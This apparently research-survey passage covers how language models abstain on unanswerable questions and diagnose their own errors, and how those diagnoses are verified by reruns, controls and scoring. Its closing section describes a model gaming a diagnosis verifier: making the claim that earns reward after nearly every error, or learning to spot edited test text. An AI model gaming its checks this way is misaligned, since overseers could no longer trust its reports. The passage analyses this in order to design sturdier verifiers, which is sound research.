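A model that already detects missing information may need very little training to act on it. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single problem. The task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing. Li and Gu had also worked on Judge-Then-Solve, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

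The training uses two copies of the same model. One receives the problem alone and attempts it. The other, which stays fixed, also receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not. For each token of the attempt, the researchers compare the two copies' probabilities for what comes next, using

loss = average over tokens of KL(copy without instruction ‖ copy with instruction),

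where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training reduces this difference, so the first copy learns to behave as if it had the instruction. Nobody tells either copy whether the payphone problem is answerable.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 744 test questions rose from 66.9% to 86.6% after ten updates, each using 32 attempts. A response counted as correct if it solved an answerable question or declined an unanswerable one. The instruction alone gave 81.9%, and one pass through about 1,100 training problems gave 82.8%. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 73.1%, less than the 75.5% it scored with the instruction.

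Li and Gu then restored the missing sentence, which gave the initial rate in the payphone problem, and repeated the training. Accuracy was 66.1%, about the same as without training. The gain therefore depended on the missing information, not on the subject or wording of the problem. This fits the method, because the two copies should behave almost identically on an answerable problem and leave little difference to train on. However, training on a different problem, an ordinary answerable arithmetic one, still raised accuracy to 74.3%, mostly because the model declined more of the unanswerable questions.

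The choice of unanswerable problem also affected accuracy. Li and Gu ranked 599 candidates by how much the two copies initially disagreed and trained on six of them. The four with high or middling disagreement gave accuracies of 81.7% to 83.9%, while the two with the least disagreement left accuracy about the same as without training. The payphone problem ranked 541st but worked better than any of the six, so the ranking can rule out poor examples but does not reliably identify the best.

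Training seems to have changed how the model responds to a gap more than its ability to notice one. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the flaw in its reasoning on nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. Training reduced this to 4.5%. A probe that separated answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's activations worked about as well on the trained model, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.957.

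The model also began to decline 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. Li and Gu report that longer training makes this worse on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's own knowledge resembles a missing premise. The two cases need different responses, because the user has to supply a missing premise, while a search might find a scientific fact the model lacks.

### Giving a reason for declining

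Some methods try to identify why a model is uncertain without training it. Nan and colleagues, for example, classify the disagreements among a model's answers, as described earlier. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model might split its ten answers between Robert Borden, who held the post until July, and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. If the answers also mention the date, the disagreement suggests that the question is ambiguous. Disagreement about whether a battery stores chemical or electrical energy instead suggests a gap in the model's knowledge.

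The separation between ambiguity and knowledge gaps was modest when the researchers tested it by clarifying the questions. On a set of ambiguous questions, clarification reduced the disagreement among Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers by 37% where o1-mini had attributed it to ambiguity and by 24% where o1-mini had attributed it to a knowledge gap. When Llama diagnosed its own answers, the reductions were 28% and 21%. This is close to self-diagnosis, but the prompt presented the answers as belonging to someone called Tom, so Llama diagnosed them from the text as an outsider would.

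The method can also identify the missing fact, which the researchers used as a search query. Adding the passage they found raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions it was most uncertain about from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama's only from 28.3% to 34.8%. Searching for the question itself would be a useful control, since it might help as much. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions the researchers inspected, the models still got 23 wrong with the added passage, usually because of faulty logic or calculation, so many of these "knowledge gaps" were at least partly failures to use knowledge.

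Because the method starts from disagreement among the model's answers, it cannot diagnose an error that the model repeats every time. The assistant with the altered refund policy would give ten identical answers and never reach the diagnostic step.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, look for conflicts that repeated answers to the same prompt may not reveal. Asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, models tend to answer "Quasimodo", a character in a novel, although a historical framing can bring out information about real people. Their method, ABCA, works as follows:

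1. Two language-model agents discuss which perspectives on the question, such as historical or literary, are relevant and how much weight each deserves.
2. The model reasons and answers from each perspective. The method estimates how reliable each answer is and combines this with the perspective's weight.
3. A program represents the answers as directions in a space of meanings and measures their average angle from the weighted centre.
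4. If the angle is large, the model declines because its knowledge conflicts. If the centre is close to phrases such as "I don't know", it declines because its knowledge is insufficient. Otherwise, it combines the answers.

With GPT-4.1, ABCA correctly declined 96.4% of the unanswerable questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 47.6% for a plain prompt. To check whether ABCA gave the right reasons for declining, Nguyen and colleagues used AVeriTeC, a set of claims labelled by fact-checkers, some as having conflicting or insufficient evidence. Among the claims it correctly declined, ABCA gave the wrong reason for 14.3% of those with conflicting evidence and 18.7% of those with insufficient evidence, a balanced accuracy of about 83%.

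This figure leaves out the claims that ABCA should have declined but did not. With GPT-4.1, it declined only 38.5% of the AVeriTeC claims it should have, so it probably gave both the right response and the right reason for about a third of them. The labels also describe the evidence available in the world, while ABCA examines what the model has stored. If a model has stored only one side of a disputed claim, "insufficient knowledge" describes its state accurately but counts as an error. A conflict in what the model has stored does not show which version is false, so even a correct label would not identify the corrupted information.

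### Practising the skill behind an error

When an error comes from poor reasoning, the model may need practice instead of more information. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, a method that uses a model's past errors to choose its next exercises. One model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, learns to answer them. A separate diagnostician, by default a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, names the causes of the solver's errors.

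In one example, the solver had to find x in

log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3.

The algebra gives two values, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but only the first is valid, because x must be greater than 5. One attempt checked this and another did not. The diagnostician looked for the earliest difference in their reasoning and recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step. The challenger then wrote new questions that required such checks. On a later question, √(x + 6) = x, the solver at first accepted both 3 and −2, but after further training it tested both values and rejected −2.

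DiagEvo keeps a list of causes and counts how often each recurs. It assigns more exercises to frequent causes but leaves some questions unguided so that new weaknesses can appear. When the solver's answers to questions about a cause agree with each other at least 70% of the time on average, DiagEvo marks the cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly.

Training raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-8B-Base, the solver in the main tests, from 63.4% to 72.3%. The same kind of training without the recorded causes reached 69.5%, so the diagnoses seem to have added about 3 points. Replacing the small diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter one added only 1 more point. Giving the challenger causes taken from unrelated errors could test whether the diagnoses need to be accurate, much as Zhou and colleagues shuffled the reports in CREDIT's training examples.

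The main risk is that DiagEvo has no reference answers and treats the most common of the solver's 12 answers to each question as correct. If most attempts at the logarithm problem had kept both values, the attempt that checked them would count as the failure. The diagnostician would then have to explain what was wrong with a sound solution, and training would reward the solver for repeating the majority's mistake. The mastery rule has the same weakness, because the solver can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

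Wei and colleagues measured how often the majority answer was right on 200 questions with answers that people had checked. In unguided training, it was right 83% of the time after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Training with the recorded causes raised the fifth-round figure to 72%. It rose to 75% when they also discarded questions on which the leading answer had less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. Even then, the solver's mathematics average fell from 72.3% to 71.4% over the next two rounds.

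## How a self-diagnosis can be verified

If a model correctly attributes its error to a false document, it would have answered differently without that document. Anyone who can rerun the model with the document removed can check this. Diagnoses of missing or misread information have similar implications, but each kind of diagnosis needs its own test, because a change that fixes one kind of error often fixes the others too.

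### A test for each claim

If someone added "full-price items have a 30-day refund period" to the kettle customer's question, the shop's assistant would probably answer correctly whether the search step had missed the policy, someone had altered it or the model had read the wrong line. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause by itself, so the tester also has to establish what the original context contained.

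| Claim | Condition on the original context | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| "It was missing" | The fact was absent | Supplying the fact restores the right answer |
| "It was corrupted" | A statement in it was false | Removing or correcting the statement changes the answer |
| "I misread it" | The information was present and correct | A faithful reading gives the right answer |

To separate missing information from a recall failure, the tester also needs a closed-book test.

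If an assistant attributes its wrong answer to a corrupted refund policy, deleting the policy can confirm that the answer depended on it. But only correcting the policy shows that the assistant would have answered correctly without the corruption.

To check a claimed misreading, the tester can have the same model quote the line that applies to kettles and answer from it. A person or another model should also read the document independently. If careful readers disagree about what the document means, the document may be at fault.

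### Checking a claim of insufficient context

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, wrote down a formal version of the first condition. Their system, AgentScope, looks for steps where an agent claims that it lacks information, for example by writing "cannot be determined". Let n be such a step and W₁, …, Wₘ the earlier parts of the run. The failure counts as insufficient context if

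infoAbsent(claim at n, W₁, …, Wₘ) is true,

where a language model judges whether the information is absent from all of those parts. If the information is present in at least one of them, the failure counts as a "context miss", which is a kind of misreading. The same label covers an agent that reaches a definite conclusion without support from the context.

Suppose the shop's assistant replies that it cannot determine the refund period. AgentScope would search everything the assistant had received. If AgentScope found only the delivery page and the opening hours, it would accept the claim, but if it found the refund policy, it would record a context miss.

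This check covers only half of the test for missing information, because AgentScope does not supply the missing fact and rerun the agent. Even with the policy, the assistant might still have picked the wrong line. As formally defined, both checks also require a claim that something is missing, so neither would apply to the assistant that confidently answered "14 days".

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 planted failures of ten types. It identified the right type in 42% to 46% of them, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model that read the whole log at once. A diagnosis counted as correct if any of the types it listed was right, which favors a diagnoser that lists several. These figures combine all ten types, so they do not show how reliable the check for insufficient context is.

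*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) accepts a set of suspected errors as the root cause only if editing them and rerunning the agent turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### Two sources of the same wrong answer

As noted at the outset, removing one source changes nothing if another supports the same wrong answer.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated information hides a dependence in this way. They used long documents with charts, where the same fact often appears more than once. In one report, the share of voters who had seen "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in two charts and two passages of text. The researchers first covered only the location that a benchmark listed as the source of a fact, then every copy they had found. In four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers held when only the listed location was covered but changed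 when all the known copies were. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of the answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result.

These answers were correct, but a repeated falsehood would have the same effect. The remedy is to remove all copies together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this shows the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model read. It also requires finding all the copies. Masking every block of text that contained the key number or phrase removed the answer effectively, but covered three times as much of the page as a method that checked each candidate first.

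Joint removal is harder when one of the sources is the model's memory, because a tester can't simply delete it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) instead changed a value in the retrieved passages, as in the conflict experiments, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Depending on the model, answers came from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the test could decide. In the shop example, the tester could change the altered policy from 14 days to 21. An answer of 21 would show that the document can control the answer. If the assistant still answered 14, that would show it can reach that number without the document.

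A test that changes a fact in a document to see whether the model's answer changes has to change every mention of that fact, and the new value has to be plausible. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that read the year from the title seemed to be answering from memory, which roughly doubled the measured rate of memory use. Qwen2.5-7B appeared to use its memory in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, but in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may well rely on a document that agrees with its memory but reject the same document once it contains an absurd date.

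In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to stop the model from answering from memory. They replace the names in both the question and the documents with invented ones, then check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the documents were probably enough to produce it. The test works less well when the model relies on a general habit. Renaming the shop would stop the assistant from using what it remembers about that shop, but the assistant could still associate refunds with 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues also note that a failed test doesn't show whether the model, the documents or something else was at fault.

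### Causes that act together

Some errors need two faults at once. The assistant might believe a customer's false claim about the refund period only because the search step also failed to find the policy. Correcting either fault would then prevent the error. To distinguish this from a case where either fault is enough, the tester has to try every combination:

| Faults left in place | Answer if both are needed | Answer if either is enough |
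|---|---|---|
| Neither | right | right |
| Only A | right | wrong |
| Only B | right | wrong |
| A and B | wrong | wrong |

If both are needed, testing one repair at a time makes each fault look fully responsible. If either is enough, the same tests make both look innocent. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes dividing the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each fault adds to the chance of failure over all the orders in which the faults could be introduced. With two faults and v as the probability of failure,

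responsibility of A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

Shah tested this on an artificial system in which two steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure. The method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility, close to the correct equal split, and assigned almost none to an irrelevant third step.

The formula gives each fault a share of one half in both columns of the table, even though one repair is enough in the first case and the second needs two. An engineer most needs to know how many repairs are required, and the shares don't show this, so a tester should also report the results for each combination. The number of combinations doubles with every suspected fault and reaches 1,024 for ten, so Shah estimates the shares from a sample of orders.

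### Luck and imperfect reruns

A model may answer correctly on a second attempt even if the repair had no effect. Shah notes that the outputs of hosted models can vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

*CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns a failure into a success. A step can meet this test by chance. At the 27.7% success rate that Canale and Soulis found for unchanged actions, five useless replacements would produce at least one success 80% of the time.

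The remedy is to run both the original and the edited prompt many times and compare how often the behavior occurs. *Would this change your answer?* uses 30 responses for each version of a prompt. It counts a claimed cause as real if the edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as false if the change is at most 15 points, and leaves out the cases in between. With fewer responses, chance alone can more easily produce a large difference. Suppose a model is right half the time and the edit has no effect. The two rates would still differ by at least 50 points in about 11% of tests with five responses per version, but in fewer than one in 5,000 tests with 30.

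Repetition does not help if every rerun starts from the wrong state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each saved copy with a fixed program. The environment's tools failed at random, but the saved copies did not record the position in the random number sequence. Five copies restored from the same point always agreed with each other, so comparing them would never have revealed the omission. However, they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed rarely and at 20 when tools failed more often. The researchers found the problem by comparing an unedited rerun with the original, and fixed it by saving the position too.

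Changing a document can also alter its length, wording or order, so the control should make a similar change that keeps the facts the same, as MemDoctor's control edits do. Rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later step, which can make a harmless early step look influential. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the failure rate by more than chance.

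### Hints that give away the answer

Supplying a missing fact sometimes supplies the answer. If the tester adds "the refund period is 30 days" and the assistant replies "30 days", the restoration has succeeded, but it would have done so after almost any kind of error. When a single fact answers the question, a successful restoration is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing, and most of the evidence has to come from searching the context. A failed restoration is more informative because it suggests that something else is also wrong.

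The tester can make the test harder by restoring the whole policy, including the line about sale items, so the assistant still has to find the line that applies. For multi-step questions, the tester can supply the missing fact but not the conclusion. A second run with an irrelevant passage of the same length shows how much adding text helps regardless of its content.

Feedback can also reveal the correct answer. For example, telling a model that it got a yes-or-no question wrong tells it the right answer. Where possible, the model should diagnose its error before it learns the correct answer, so that it cannot infer the diagnosis from that answer.

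### Scoring the diagnoses

Once the tests have established the causes, they can serve as an answer key. Suppose they show that 600 of 1,000 errors came from misread information, 250 from missing information and 150 from corrupted information. A diagnoser that always answers "misread" is right 60% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is

(100% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 33.3%,

which is no better than guessing. Another diagnoser identifies 70% of the misread cases, 70% of the missing ones and 60% of the corrupted ones. It is right in 420 + 175 + 90 = 685 cases, or 68.5%, and its balanced accuracy is 66.7%. The two diagnosers are only 8.5 points apart on ordinary accuracy but 33 points apart on balanced accuracy.

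Balanced accuracy still doesn't measure how often a particular diagnosis is right. If the second diagnoser's mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels, it would blame corrupted information about 218 times and be right 90 times, or 41%. A company that checked its documents after each such report would find nothing wrong with them more than half the time.

The test should also include correct answers, because a model in use doesn't know in advance which of its answers are wrong. Add 4,000 correct answers and a fourth label, "no error". Suppose the diagnoser still gives every wrong answer a cause, as before, but also finds a cause for 10% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy rises to

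(70% + 70% + 60% + 90%) / 4 = 72.5%.

The model now names a cause 1,400 times and is right 685 times (49%), so its reports are less trustworthy than before, even though its score has improved.

Whether such reports are worth acting on depends on the costs. Abbas and colleagues derived a rule for flagging citations that misstate where a claim came from. If missing a real case costs c times as much as a false flag, flagging helps only when

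share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c).

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, more than half of the flags must be right for flagging to help. Their best detector reached only 45%, so flagging did not help for any of the six models. If a wrong diagnosis is as bad as a false flag, the 49% in the example would also fall just short. It would be enough if a missed cause were three times as bad, since the threshold would then be 25%.

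### The outside-observer control

A model can score well on all of these tests without knowing anything special about itself. If the transcript contains a policy about sale items and a question about a full-price kettle, any competent reader can see what went wrong. To test for self-knowledge, researchers give another model the same transcript and check whether the model that made the error diagnoses it more accurately.

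The observer's ability affects this comparison. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting whether either model would answer correctly. The study tested only predictions of whether an answer was right, but a more knowledgeable observer could also be better at diagnosing why an answer was wrong.

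Having two models diagnose each other as well as themselves can separate self-knowledge from general ability. Let s(A, B) be the score of model A when it diagnoses model B's errors. Then

self-advantage = ½ [s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B)].

If A is simply the better diagnoser, its lead in the first pair cancels its lead in the second. The observer also needs the same training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior and each other's. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself. Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction, but it may come from the model solving the question again without the hint.

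*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a third comparison, in which a model judges text it wrote but is given only the prompt and the text, as an outsider would be. Applied to errors, this comparison could show whether having produced an answer helps a model diagnose what went wrong, or whether any benefit comes only from being the same model as the one that produced it.

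A simple program may be enough to serve as the outsider whose predictions are compared with a model's self-diagnosis. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly their activations favored a remembered fact or a contradicting document. They trained a basic classifier on little more than two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It sorted the strength of Gemma 3 27B's remembered belief into three levels with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma. The names alone evidently contained enough information to match the accuracy of the model's reports.

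### Accurate and introspective reports

A diagnosis is accurate if it names the cause that the reruns support. It is introspective only if it also uses information from the model's internal state that can't be recovered from the transcript. Singh and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I was guessing". They argue that a program could pass an accuracy test without doing this, for example by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became unusually large.

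Researchers tested whether four open models could detect deliberate changes to their activations. The models often reported a change when only the prompt was unusual, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Without unusual prompts in the test, their reports would have seemed more specific to activation changes than they were.

Someone repairing a refund assistant needs only an accurate diagnosis, however the model arrives at it. Introspection matters more when nobody can rerun the model or the transcript does not contain the cause, but a diagnosis is also hardest to verify in those cases.

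### Training against the verifier

A test that measures diagnoses well may stop working once a model trains on its results, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. It may learn to choose the most common label. Balancing the causes removes that strategy, but the model can also exploit weaknesses in the tests. If the verifier accepted "it was missing" whenever supplying the fact restored the right answer, the model could make that claim after nearly every error and usually be rewarded. The verifier therefore has to check independently that the fact was absent.

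The model may also learn to recognise edited text, so the final test should include causes of error that were not used in training, such as outdated pages or contradictory policies. Testing only on new questions with the same kind of edit would not reveal this problem.

Natural failures are a stronger test than planted ones because nobody designed their causes. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The paper's own method trains models on behavior found mainly in real conversations, with labels obtained by editing prompts. The improvement carried over to planted hints and to a new source of prompts. The trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcript, but did not clearly surpass it.

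Training on written explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but they misled stronger models because their specific claims were often wrong. A verifier that relied on a weaker model could have rewarded those explanations. Checking explanations by experiment is affordable for a sample of failures, since a full investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost about one to two dollars.
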